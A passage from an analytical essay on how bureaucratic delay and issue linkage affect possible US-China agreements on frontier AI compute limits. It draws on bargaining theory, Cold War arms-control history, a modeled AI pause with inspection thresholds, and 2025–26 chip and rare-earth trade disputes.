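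Other factors also affected the outcome in each case. Ford faced a challenge from Ronald Reagan for his party's nomination in 1976, so he had reason to fear any agreement that the Pentagon could attack. French nuclear testing made a strict ban more popular in 1995. The American CFC industry had largely stopped fighting controls by 1987. In 1976 and 1982 the Soviet government itself rejected the terms, and agreement within Washington would not have changed its decision.

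## What does delay do to the chance of an AI agreement?

Whether delay hurts an AI agreement depends on what changes in the meantime. A few extra months may let American departments settle a position, or let engineers find a way to check a training run. But a company may also use that time to finish the system negotiators hoped to prevent.

### Holding out, or having no answer

When Washington is late to reply, Beijing cannot easily tell whether the Americans are holding out for better terms or still arguing among themselves. If Beijing thinks the delay is a tactic when the Americans are really undecided, it may conclude that they are stonewalling and harden its own position. A White House briefing paper from February 1976 raised the concern that Brezhnev would draw the same conclusion. Beijing might instead improve an offer that nobody in Washington had turned down, which would benefit the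 Americans. If they are in fact holding out but Beijing thinks they are undecided, it has little reason to concede anything and can wait for the dispute to end or court the department it likes best.

Negotiators have reasons to hide whether they are holding out or lack instructions. Those who are holding out can say their departments need more time, which sounds less hostile than a refusal, while those without instructions can present their silence as firmness.

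### Why a government that knows what it wants may still wait

Governments that lose less by waiting tend to get better terms. Ariel Rubinstein showed why in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). In his model, two parties take turns proposing how to divide something worth 1, and each refusal delays agreement by a round. Each party has a discount factor, d₁ or d₂, which is the fraction of a share's value that remains if the share arrives one round later. With a factor of 0.9, a share loses a tenth of its value each round. A party accepts any offer at least as good as refusing and making its own proposal in the next round. If both reason this way and party 1 proposes first, party 1 gets (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂).

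If both parties' discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 53 per cent of the gains. If the other party is less patient, with a factor of 0.8, the proposer gets 71 per cent. An American president who badly wanted a result before a summit would therefore do worse than one who could let the date pass. But the parties in Rubinstein's model agree in the first round, because each can work out what the other will accept, so the model doesn't explain why governments wait.

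Uncertainty gives negotiators a reason to delay. In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (1987), Anat Admati and Motty Perry analysed how a party can delay to show that it doesn't need a deal much. A house buyer who is not very keen can take weeks to reply. A keen buyer would lose too much by doing the same, so the seller can infer from the wait that the buyer is not very keen. Similarly, a government that could do without a compute limit might show this by waiting several months.

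Delay is a weak signal of firmness if the government might be undecided. Suppose Beijing thinks Washington is equally likely to be firm or ready to settle. A firm government would stay silent for three months nine times in ten, and one ready to settle only twice in ten. After three silent months, Beijing should put the chance that Washington is firm at 82 per cent. Suppose instead that Beijing sees a 40 per cent chance that Washington has no position, with the other 60 per cent split equally between firm and ready to settle. If an undecided government would stay silent eight times in ten, Beijing should now put the chance of firmness at 42 per cent and the chance of indecision at 49 per cent, so Washington would have lost three months without giving much evidence that it is firm.

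Two governments that both hold out are in what economists call a war of attrition, in which the first to give in gets the worse deal. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) includes such a contest in a model of treaties. Two governments must choose between two agreements, and each prefers a different one. After one gives in, both have to keep the agreement, although either could gain for a while by cheating.

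Political scientists had argued that governments cooperate more easily if they care about the future, because a cheat loses the benefits of later cooperation. Fearon accepts this but finds that it also makes them bargain harder. If they don't settle at once, the expected wait is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x − y is how much better one agreement is than the other for the government that prefers it, c₁ and c₂ are what each loses per year without an agreement, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. If x − y is 0.2, both costs are 0.1 and r is 10 per cent a year, they can expect to wait two years. If they care more about the future, so that r is 5 per cent, the wait is four years. If the cost of having no agreement rises to 0.5 for each of them, the wait at 10 per cent drops to about 13 months.

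Governments would have reason to bargain longer over a permanent ceiling on training runs than over a two-year one. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), by Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, provides some evidence for this. In a random sample of agreements on different subjects, governments had bargained twice as long over agreements with no end date as over those with an end date or an otherwise short life. An expiry date might shorten talks on AI too, but it would make the limit less durable.

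Fearon also connects tactical delay with quarrels among departments. Governments could trade many small concessions, as people do over the price of a car. Fearon suggests they often don't, partly because a leader must get his bureaucracies and interest groups to agree on every new offer. If Washington took four months to agree on an opening figure for a compute ceiling, its negotiators would be reluctant to ask for another, so they would hold out for the first figure whether or not anyone had chosen to.

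Talks can also be delayed because nobody believes the agreement would last. In Fearon's model, governments that expect cheating to go unnoticed have no reason to bargain seriously. They can hold out forever, or sign at once without intending to comply. This could describe the present talks on AI, since regulators still depend on figures that developers report themselves. If so, settling the departments' differences would do little to speed up talks on a compute limit until someone had a better way to check compliance.

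Optimism can also cause delay. In *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, Simsek and Yildiz consider parties whose bargaining power changes only with important events such as elections. Each party knows its present strength but may expect the next event to help it. Optimistic parties delay if they also expect bargaining power to last longer after the event than it does now. Before an American presidential election, for example, both governments might wait because each thinks the result will favour it for the next four years. The release of a stronger AI model would give them the same reason to wait only if they expected the resulting lead to last.

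### How long do talks usually take?

The best figures on how long negotiations take are for trade agreements. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, collected the start and end dates of talks on 88 regional trade agreements between 1988 and 2009. The talks lasted 28 months on average, but their length varied widely. India and Sri Lanka signed an agreement in 1998 after 26 days of talks, while Australia and South Korea took almost 14 years.

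The number of countries mattered most. In Moser and Rose's statistical model, doubling the number of partners made talks about a third less likely to conclude at any given time. Talks between countries from different regions were about half as likely to conclude as talks within a region. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner. Worldwide trade rounds show a similar pattern. In 1947, 23 countries needed six months, while the 123 countries in the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, needed 91 months. The later rounds also took on harder subjects, so the number of countries alone may not explain the difference.

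An agreement between the United States and China would have the advantage of involving only two parties, but they would have no earlier limit on frontier AI to copy. Groups of democracies take longer over trade agreements that go well beyond those they have already signed, probably because voters and companies worry about unfamiliar terms. This pattern doesn't appear among less democratic partners, so the lack of a precedent might slow Washington more than Beijing.

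None of these figures shows that long talks are more likely to fail. Moser and Rose included only agreements that governments eventually signed, and Bearce and colleagues also sampled agreements, so both studies leave out talks that lasted years and then collapsed. A delegation could infer that two years of bargaining is normal, but not that its chances of reaching agreement are as good in the second year as in the first.

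### Missiles with several warheads, 1969–70

The best-known claim that delay prevented an arms agreement concerns multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send each of several warheads to a different target. The United States first flight-tested two missiles with MIRVs on 16 August 1968. Talks with Moscow on strategic arms were about to begin, but the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia four days later and President Johnson postponed the talks. President Nixon ordered a review of American policy after taking office in January 1969, and the talks did not open until that November, with test flights continuing throughout the delay.

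American agencies disagreed about whether a ban could be verified. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to stop the tests before the weapon was ready. No commander would trust such a missile without repeated flights, and American ships, radars and satellites could watch Soviet flights from outside the Soviet Union. His agency therefore thought it could police a ban on testing without inspectors there. The Joint Chiefs and the Defense Department wanted the missiles to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and insisted that a ban would require inspectors on Soviet territory. The agencies also disagreed about the SS-9, a large missile that Moscow was testing with three warheads. The Pentagon thought this weapon was further advanced than the CIA did.

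In Vienna in April 1970, the American delegation proposed a ban on testing and deploying the missiles, with inspectors visiting missile sites. Both sides could go on producing them. The Soviet delegation proposed a ban on production and deployment that would allow testing and involve no inspectors.

Each proposal suited the government that made it. The United States had already tested its missiles many times, so its proposed test ban would have left the Soviet Union behind, and American factories could have stockpiled missiles for use if the treaty collapsed. The Soviet plan would have let Moscow catch up on testing, and American satellites could not show what a Soviet factory was making. Smith, in his memoir *Doubletalk* (1980), criticises the American demand for inspectors, which Moscow was almost certain to refuse.

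That spring the Senate had voted 72 to 6 to urge both countries to suspend further deployments. But the Air Force began putting the new Minuteman III missiles into silos in June, while the delegations were still in Vienna. On 4 August the United States presented a new proposal that left out the ban. The Soviet Union tested its own version in 1973 and began deploying it in the mid-1970s. Kissinger told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

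Delay made a ban harder. Each American test flight gave Moscow less reason to accept a ban on testing. Once the Air Force had deployed the missiles, a ban would have required it to remove them. Verification also became harder, because a satellite can photograph a silo but can't count the warheads on the missile inside.

However, an earlier start probably would not have produced an agreement. Delay probably lost the two governments an opportunity, but neither was eager to take it. In the spring of 1970, before any deployment, they were discussing a ban but disagreed over its substance. Moscow wanted to test the weapon before giving it up. The Pentagon wanted to keep it, and Nixon did not drop the demand for inspectors. *Making the MIRV* (1975), Ted Greenwood's history of the programme, describes how several parts of the military supported it for different reasons, so officials opposed to it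 would have faced strong resistance in 1968 as well.

Only part of the delay came from the government's unsettled position. Johnson postponed the talks to protest an invasion, while Nixon's officials needed time to work out what they wanted. By April 1970 the delegation had an official position, but it included a condition that let opponents of a ban avoid arguing against it.

### What can happen in six months?

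The distinction between a weapon in development and one in service also applies to AI. A ban on a system that nobody has trained takes no product away from any company, and inspectors could look for the large data centre needed to train it. Once the system is trained, its developer can copy the files to another building or country, and inspectors might never find every copy.

A dangerous AI capability can go from hypothetical to real within months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated that model as a "High" cybersecurity risk in February, as a precaution. In September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the next level, "Critical". Diplomats who began drafting a ban on "Critical" systems in February would have been discussing something no company was known to have. By September, OpenAI had one and was releasing it to customers with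 its most dangerous cyber functions blocked.

Broader measurements suggest something similar. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this task length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using an 80 per cent success rate. At those rates, task length grows roughly 2.7 to 4 times in six months. METR warns that its tests are unreliable for tasks above 16 hours, so nobody can be sure that the newest systems still follow the trend.

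A compute limit would become outdated more predictably. If the computing power behind frontier systems keeps doubling every six months, it will grow about 25-fold in the 28 months that an average regional trade agreement takes. In the earlier example, the State Department would accept a ceiling of 10^26.5 FLOP and the Commerce Department wanted 10^27, a difference of about ten months' growth. If the departments argued for that long, companies might be planning runs above 10^27 FLOP by the time Commerce won, and Commerce would have reason to ask for a higher ceiling.

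### How a pause could run out of time

Growing compute could also undermine an agreement after governments sign it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop trying to make their systems more capable but continue safety research and keep adding chips. The pause holds only if each country could respond in time if the other secretly resumed capabilities work.

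The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. It learns more when the gap is wide, because there is more to copy. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy each month and relies increasingly on its own research. With Gan's numbers, it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

Gan then assumes that the chips and data centres in each country double every six months, even during the pause. Four times as much compute makes research twice as fast, so a country's capacity for research doubles every year. The gap between the two countries' best systems stays the same, but the follower could close it faster the longer the pause lasts. It needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day, but less than six if it starts after two years.

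The leader therefore has less time to discover the cheating and needs more intensive monitoring to deter it. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings per month while a country is cheating. If the other side has w months to respond, the chance of at least one finding in that time is 1 − e^(−mw).

Each government compares four outcomes. It gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. It gets 3.2 if it breaks out and the other side doesn't respond in time, and 0.6 if it waits while the other side breaks out. A cheat who is caught ends up in the race and gets 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if

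e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0,

which works out as m ≥ 0.383/w. On the first day, when w is 12 months, this requires 0.032 findings a month. Inspectors would then have only about a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, but that is enough to make cheating no better than complying.

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff. In the example, m findings a month lower it by 27 times m. Before that loss, the pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month.

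| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The most monitoring that either country will pay for is enough to deter cheating as long as catching up takes at least 6.89 months. In Gan's calibration, the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but it would cost more than the pause was worth.

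If monitoring costs half as much, both countries will buy twice as much of it and need a window of only 3.45 months. The pause then holds through month 31.8. About four months of the planned 36 remain at that point, and a country that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before both sides were due to restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause can't be supported even on the first day.

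The most worrying result for a divided government is that responding slowly to a violation shortens the pause. The figure of 18.9 months assumes that a country restarts its own programme as soon as it learns of a violation. If restarting takes one month, the pause holds only to month 14.8, and if it takes two, to month 10.9. American departments might well spend two months arguing about what an inspector had found, since they took longer than that to agree on a chip rule in 2026.

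These dates depend on numbers that Gan chose. Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and strategic control, and the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Different numbers can change the dates a lot. If compute doubles every three months, the pause holds only until month 10.9. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and at the original monitoring cost the pause never becomes possible. Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the example the leader would still reach the most advanced systems first after restarting. Even if a pause is possible, the two countries may race anyway because each expects the other to.

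### Does the clock run before anyone signs?

Gan's model counts months from the start of a pause, so month 18.9 is not a deadline for signing an agreement. If two governments began a pause in 2028 instead of 2027, the count would start in 2028. The model does not directly estimate how long they can safely spend negotiating.

Delay before signing would matter if it changed the starting conditions. China might use the time to match the United States in computing power. In Gan's example, that would cut the initial time to respond from 12 months to 4.4, less than the 6.89 needed for a pause to begin. If engineers also halved the cost of monitoring in that period, the two countries would need only 3.45 months, and a pause could begin. Whether a year of waiting helped would depend on which change happened faster.

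Gan also finds that a pause can be fragile at the beginning. The example above gives a race a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, but in the underlying scenario the chance is 80 per cent. At that level of risk, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. After about six months of safety research during the pause, a race would be less dangerous and the threat would become credible. At the original monitoring cost, the pause would then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. This is a reason to have safety research well advanced before a pause begins, and a better argument than most for negotiators who want to wait.

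### When waiting helps

The usual reason to wait is that better verification would make cheating harder and deprive opponents of their best argument. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take five and a half to eight years for enough AI chips to carry meters, during which compute would double at least 11 times if the present trend held. A government that refused to sign anything until the meters were ready would probably be negotiating about systems that no one can describe today. It could instead wait for something more modest, such as a trial in which inspectors try to detect a training run of a known size.

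Clearer evidence of danger could also help the departments agree. The scientists who studied small nuclear tests in 1995 had good data from decades of explosions, and their report helped President Clinton decide. Officials arguing over AI have much less data. If they disagree about whether a system could help an amateur make a pathogen, a careful experiment might settle the question within months. An accident would provide more convincing evidence, but nobody would choose to wait for one.

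A position is also more useful in negotiations with other countries if it has already survived an argument at home. Another few weeks of work on Ford's January 1976 plan might have exposed the Navy's doubts before Kissinger reached Moscow.

Waiting is easier to defend if someone is responsible for finishing the missing work by a set date. In the talks on biological weapons, no one made the American departments agree, and more than six years passed without a settled position.

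## What happens when AI limits are tied to chips, trade or other issues?

Two governments that can't agree on an AI limit by itself might agree if one of them added something the other wanted, such as chips or lower tariffs. The addition could also prevent a deal they were about to make. The outcome depends largely on which officials at home gain a say over the package.

### Trading one issue for another

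The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett made the classic case for linkage in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979). Governments seldom pay each other cash for concessions. An agreement that helps one country and hurts another therefore tends to fail, even when the first would gain more than the second would lose. If the two countries can find another agreement that helps the second and hurts the first, they can sign both.

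In *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983), James Sebenius pointed out that negotiators choose how many issues to discuss. Adding or removing an issue can create or eliminate room for a deal.

Suppose Washington wants inspectors in both countries' data centres to check a compute limit, and Beijing wants licences for a chip that Washington withholds. The table gives invented values for each item, relative to having no agreement. The Commerce Department dislikes inspections because American companies would have to admit inspectors too.

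| Item | China | State | Commerce | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | −3 | +4 | −2 | +2 |
| Chip licences for China | +5 | −1 | +3 | −5 |
| Chinese magnets for American arms makers | −1 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| A halt to arms sales to Taiwan | +3 | −4 | 0 | −5 |

China and Commerce would both reject a deal that covered only inspections. If Washington adds the chip licences, the combined deal gives China a net gain of 2, State 3 and Commerce 1, but Defense has a net loss of 3. A president who can overrule Defense could make that deal. Otherwise, the president could ask for the magnets as well, and then China and all three departments would gain. If Beijing also demanded a halt to arms sales to Taiwan, State and Defense would both lose, and the deal would collapse unless that demand was dropped.

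The government can make these calculations only if each department has estimated its own gains and losses. If Defense had not worked out how much the chips would help the Chinese military, nobody could say whether the magnets were enough compensation. The unsettled position on chips would then delay an agreement on inspections, even if the departments had long since settled their views on inspections.

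Linkage can also be a threat. Beijing might threaten to cut off magnets that American carmakers already buy unless Washington grants the licences. Suppose the United States would be worse off by 6 if it lost the magnets and by 3 if it granted the licences. Washington would do better to give in, but it would have lost nothing if Beijing had not linked the two issues. A country that gives in to such a threat has good reason to find another supplier, and to expect the same threat again until it does.

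### Who gets a say at home

In *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (2001), the political scientist Christina Davis describes linking issues in a negotiation as a way to broaden the stakes and mobilise domestic lobbying. When a negotiation covers only food imports, farmers and the agriculture ministry tend to dominate their government's decision. If it also covers manufactured goods, exporters of cars and machinery stand to lose if the talks fail over food, so they have a reason to press for concessions. According to the political scientist Boram Lee, the American government has long combined trade with other issues to widen support for trade agreements at home.

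Adding an issue may also bring in a ministry that refuses the deal. In November 1969 President Nixon agreed to return Okinawa, which the United States had governed since the war, to Japan. In return, Prime Minister Eisaku Satō privately promised to limit Japanese textile exports, as Nixon wanted, to help American manufacturers. But Satō did not control Japan's trade ministry or its textile companies, and they refused. *The Textile Wrangle* (1979), by I. M. Destler, Haruhiro Fukui and Hideo Satō, recounts the two years of quarrelling that followed, which ended only after Nixon threatened to impose quotas.

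In the AI talks, chip licences would benefit Nvidia, which sells the chips, but the companies that build frontier models would be inspected and would face stronger Chinese competitors. Davis's exporters had a direct interest in getting farmers to make concessions. Nvidia could lobby for the package but could not accept inspections on behalf of OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Alliances and farm trade

Researchers had little systematic evidence on whether linking issues produces agreements until they collected data on failed talks. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) combined new records of failed European alliance negotiations with a database of signed treaties, covering 1860 to 1945. He used matching to compare negotiations that were similar in measured respects, except that only some included an offer of economic cooperation alongside the military alliance. He estimated that the offer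 raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points.

The effect is large, but matching can adjust only for recorded differences. A government that badly wanted an alliance may have been more likely both to offer trade concessions and to accept the other side's military terms. Prospective allies also usually share an enemy. Poast later argued, according to a forum published by ISSF, a scholarly network on international security, that alliance talks succeed mainly when the parties' war plans are compatible, and tend to fail when the plans are incompatible and a party has attractive alternatives. Washington and Beijing disagree about what an AI limit would be for, and each could keep racing instead.

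In *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, Poast (2013) also asked whether linkage makes governments keep their promises. The paper examined alliances with states that lay between two rivals, where invasion was likely and an ally therefore had strong reasons to back out. Alliances that included trade cooperation were more credible. That is encouraging for a compute limit, which each side would be tempted to break, though the states in the study feared a third country rather than each other.

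The evidence on farm trade is closer to the problem of a divided government. In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, Davis (2004) analysed American negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999. Both opened their farm markets more when an institution formally tied agriculture to industrial goods, because this made the connection credible. In the Tokyo Round trade talks of the 1970s, negotiators treated agriculture as a side issue. Schoppa recalls in *Agricultural Trade*, a review of Davis's book, that Europe kept its farm policy and Japan kept many of its quotas. In the next round, the Uruguay Round, governments had to accept or reject the results as a single package. Europe reformed its farm subsidies in 1992, and Japan agreed the next year to import some rice.

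The negotiators Davis studied were allies of the United States bargaining under shared trade rules, and governments that chose to link issues may already have been willing to compromise. No comparable institution links chips to AI safety. If Washington promised chip export licences in return for inspections, Beijing would have only the president's word that the Commerce Department would issue them.

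### Arms talks for help elsewhere, 1969

When Nixon took office in January 1969, Moscow had already said it was ready to discuss limits on strategic weapons. Nixon wanted something in return for starting talks, above all Soviet help in ending the war in Vietnam. He told reporters that he hoped to time and conduct the talks so that they would also bring progress on political problems such as the Middle East. On 4 February he wrote to his secretaries of state and defense that Soviet leaders could not expect to benefit from cooperation in one area while exploiting tension in another.

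In April Kissinger suggested to Dobrynin that Cyrus Vance, a former deputy secretary of defense, go to Moscow with authority to discuss Vietnam and strategic weapons together. Moscow never replied. Meanwhile the State Department and the arms control agency wanted the weapons talks for their own sake, and officials were telling journalists that the talks would start soon. In June the administration offered to begin within weeks, even though Moscow had given no help on Vietnam. Moscow accepted in October, and the talks opened in November.

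Kissinger complains in *White House Years* (1979) that pressure from the departments, Congress and the press weakened Nixon's policy of making talks with Moscow conditional on Soviet help with Vietnam. That pressure certainly made Nixon's threat to refuse talks less credible. But a united government would also have had difficulty getting that help, because Moscow supplied North Vietnam without controlling it and had to compete with China for its loyalty. Nixon was asking for something the Soviet leaders may not have been able to deliver, in return for talks that many Americans wanted anyway.

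The Soviet leaders later showed the value of keeping issues apart. In May 1972 Nixon mined North Vietnam's main harbour, two weeks before he was to visit Moscow. Brezhnev still received him, and they signed the first strategic arms agreements. If Moscow had tied the talks to the war, which it could not end, it could have lost a treaty it wanted.

### Missiles and missile defence, 1986–87

The Soviet delegation left the talks on medium-range missiles in 1983, and the talks became part of wider negotiations in 1985. That October the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suggested that the two countries could reach a separate agreement on these missiles. But he tied them to other subjects again when he met President Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986.

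The two men came close to agreeing there to remove all their medium-range missiles from Europe, keep 100 warheads each elsewhere, and make deep cuts in strategic weapons. Gorbachev would agree only if Reagan confined the Strategic Defense Initiative, his missile-defence programme, to the laboratory for ten years. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who had championed the zero option, later said he had told Reagan that this would kill the programme. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

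Most of Reagan's government could accept an agreement on missiles, but Gorbachev had made it conditional on limits to American missile defence, a concession the government's most determined members opposed. On 28 February 1987 he separated the two issues again and proposed an immediate treaty on medium-range missiles. Two weeks earlier in Moscow, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently released from internal exile, had argued that the Soviet Union could safely do this because it could overwhelm American defences cheaply. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty that December, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. Supporters of missile defence had little reason to oppose the treaty, since it did not limit their programme.

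Separating the issues was not the only reason the two sides reached a treaty. They had already come close on numbers at Reykjavik, and Gorbachev later gave up the warheads in Asia and accepted intrusive inspections. Still, he got the treaty by dropping his demand for limits on missile defence, which Reagan continued to refuse. He left strategic weapons to a later agreement, which took until 1991.

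### Chips for magnets

The US-China talks have so far mostly linked chips to minerals and tariffs. China began restricting critical minerals in response to American chip policy. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that in December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for President Biden's chip curbs. China makes 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, which is used in semiconductors and military equipment. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, Beijing added controls on seven rare earths, which are used in powerful magnets that carmakers depend on. A senior official said in an article republished by the Hindustan Times that the administration had been warned that every US car plant could shut within two or three months without more of these magnets.

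The same month, Washington blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. In July it allowed them again. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Bloomberg Television that the H20 had been "a negotiating chip" in the trade talks at Geneva and London. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had included the resumed sales in the deal on magnets. China's Commerce Ministry said Washington had made the decision on its own initiative, and so did not acknowledge that China had given anything in return.

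In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Beijing then announced much wider rare-earth controls. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, each side agreed to suspend its new rule for a year.

Both exchanges look more like the result of threats than like trades that benefited both countries. Washington gave up restrictions it had recently imposed and got back mineral supplies it had before the trade war. China also gave up little by suspending its rules, since it kept the power to apply them later. Even so, shipments have arrived more slowly than American officials want. Sky News Arabia (2026) reported in December, citing the Financial Times, that Washington says Beijing has not met its commitment on rare earths.

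Trading the controls away also made them harder to defend. A government that bans a chip as a danger to national security and then calls the ban a bargaining tool invites the other side to treat the next ban as negotiable. Such trades may also give officials a reason to impose restrictions they expect to bargain away.

### A chip Beijing did not want

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the American government 15 per cent of their revenue from chips newly permitted for sale to China. Chinese regulators questioned the security of Nvidia's H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. In December Trump allowed sales of the stronger H200 in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions that followed in January. Exports to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers for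 domestic use, and chips had to pass independent tests in the United States. The government collected its share as a 25 per cent tariff when the chips arrived for testing.

In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* revealed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. Arora's *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* reported that the requests covered the six months to May and that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* found that the disclosures listed several large approved orders as "not shipped".

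Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Those sales were about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported. If the tariff had applied to the full price of all those chips, the government would have received roughly $600 million. China had supplied less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the previous quarter, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

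Chinese demand for the H200 was weak partly because Beijing limited imports to protect its chipmakers. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" and said China was trying to build its own chips. But sellers are unlikely to have sought permission to ship 3.4 million chips without expecting customers, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. The price Chinese companies would pay for the H200 is therefore weak evidence of what their government would concede to get it.

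Chinese companies also had a chance to influence the conditions of sale without any bargaining between governments. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told members of Congress on 2 December that Commerce had shared its draft conditions with Nvidia early in the year. According to a committee summary in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, Alibaba and ByteDance supplied edits, and Teter presented the Chinese companies' position on a call with American agencies. Commerce may not have adopted any of the edits. Still, if a department consults the other side's companies while writing the terms, a negotiator who hoped to trade those terms for concessions has less to offer.

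Beijing probably cares more about access to computing power abroad, which Commerce's 16 November rule targets. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The rule's effect depends on enforcement, which Washington could offer to relax.

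### The truce that ends on 10 January

*US says China trade truce extended as Trump welcomes Xi* (2026) reports that Bessent announced an extension of the Busan truce when Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September, and that China's embassy did not immediately comment. The truce now lasts until 10 January 2027. On 24 November, China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports until 27 January. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that a separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force.

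Beijing could have retaliated for the November chip rule without announcing anything new by letting the suspension lapse three days later. It chose to wait, and the same week a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines ordered 50 Boeing jets. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing was preserving the truce and keeping the AI dispute from spilling over, but retained "a re-escalation switch". Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said American agencies had different practices. "We're having some patience for the US as it tries to decide," he added.

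Zhou's remark is unusually direct evidence that people around the Chinese government see Washington's indecision as a reason to hold off on retaliating. If Beijing expected Trump to soften the chip rule, retaliating immediately would have ended the truce and helped the officials who wrote the rule. But China also benefits from the truce and has a leadership congress in 2027, so it might have waited even if the US administration had been united.

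The truce could easily break down for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported that on 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and that Beijing said it reserved the right to respond. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that overall tariffs would stay within agreed levels. A planned deal to cut tariffs on $30 billion of each country's goods still had no start date after the Shenzhen summit.

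Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and could in principle add an AI limit to any trade deal they reach there. But tariffs can change in a week, while companies plan data centres years ahead and inspectors need time to learn their work. If the limit depended on the trade truce, a dispute over steel or magnets could end the limit just as inspectors were starting to find out whether it worked.

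### Taiwan's missiles

Trump raised the possibility of a much larger trade when he called a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, which includes Patriot missiles and a radar system, a negotiating chip. According to CNA's *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election*, he had approved $11 billion in arms in December 2025, but after meeting Xi in May he said he was holding the $14 billion package in "abeyance". Officials in Taipei thought it might slip into 2027.

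Rubio's reply that the sales were not negotiable matches a policy dating to the assurances President Reagan gave Taiwan in 1982. American law also requires the government to provide Taiwan with the means to defend itself. Taiwan's defence minister insisted in September that arms sales had not changed, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026).

The delay in the arms package for Taiwan may not be a concession. NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump* reported that Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, said the timing was largely up to Trump, but that the administration also had to consider the war in the Middle East. No public report identifies anything China gave in return, including on AI. Beijing gets most of the benefit while the package is on hold, so Trump would have to threaten to release it, or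 promise never to release it, before he could expect anything in return.

Offering concessions on Taiwan in exchange for an AI limit would also draw Taiwan's supporters in Congress into the debate. Four Republicans pressed the administration in September to release the weapons. Senators who might have accepted inspections of data centres could reject them if they were tied to a bargain over Taiwan's defence, much as Reagan rejected a missile deal that included limits on his defence programme.

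### "Not up for negotiation"

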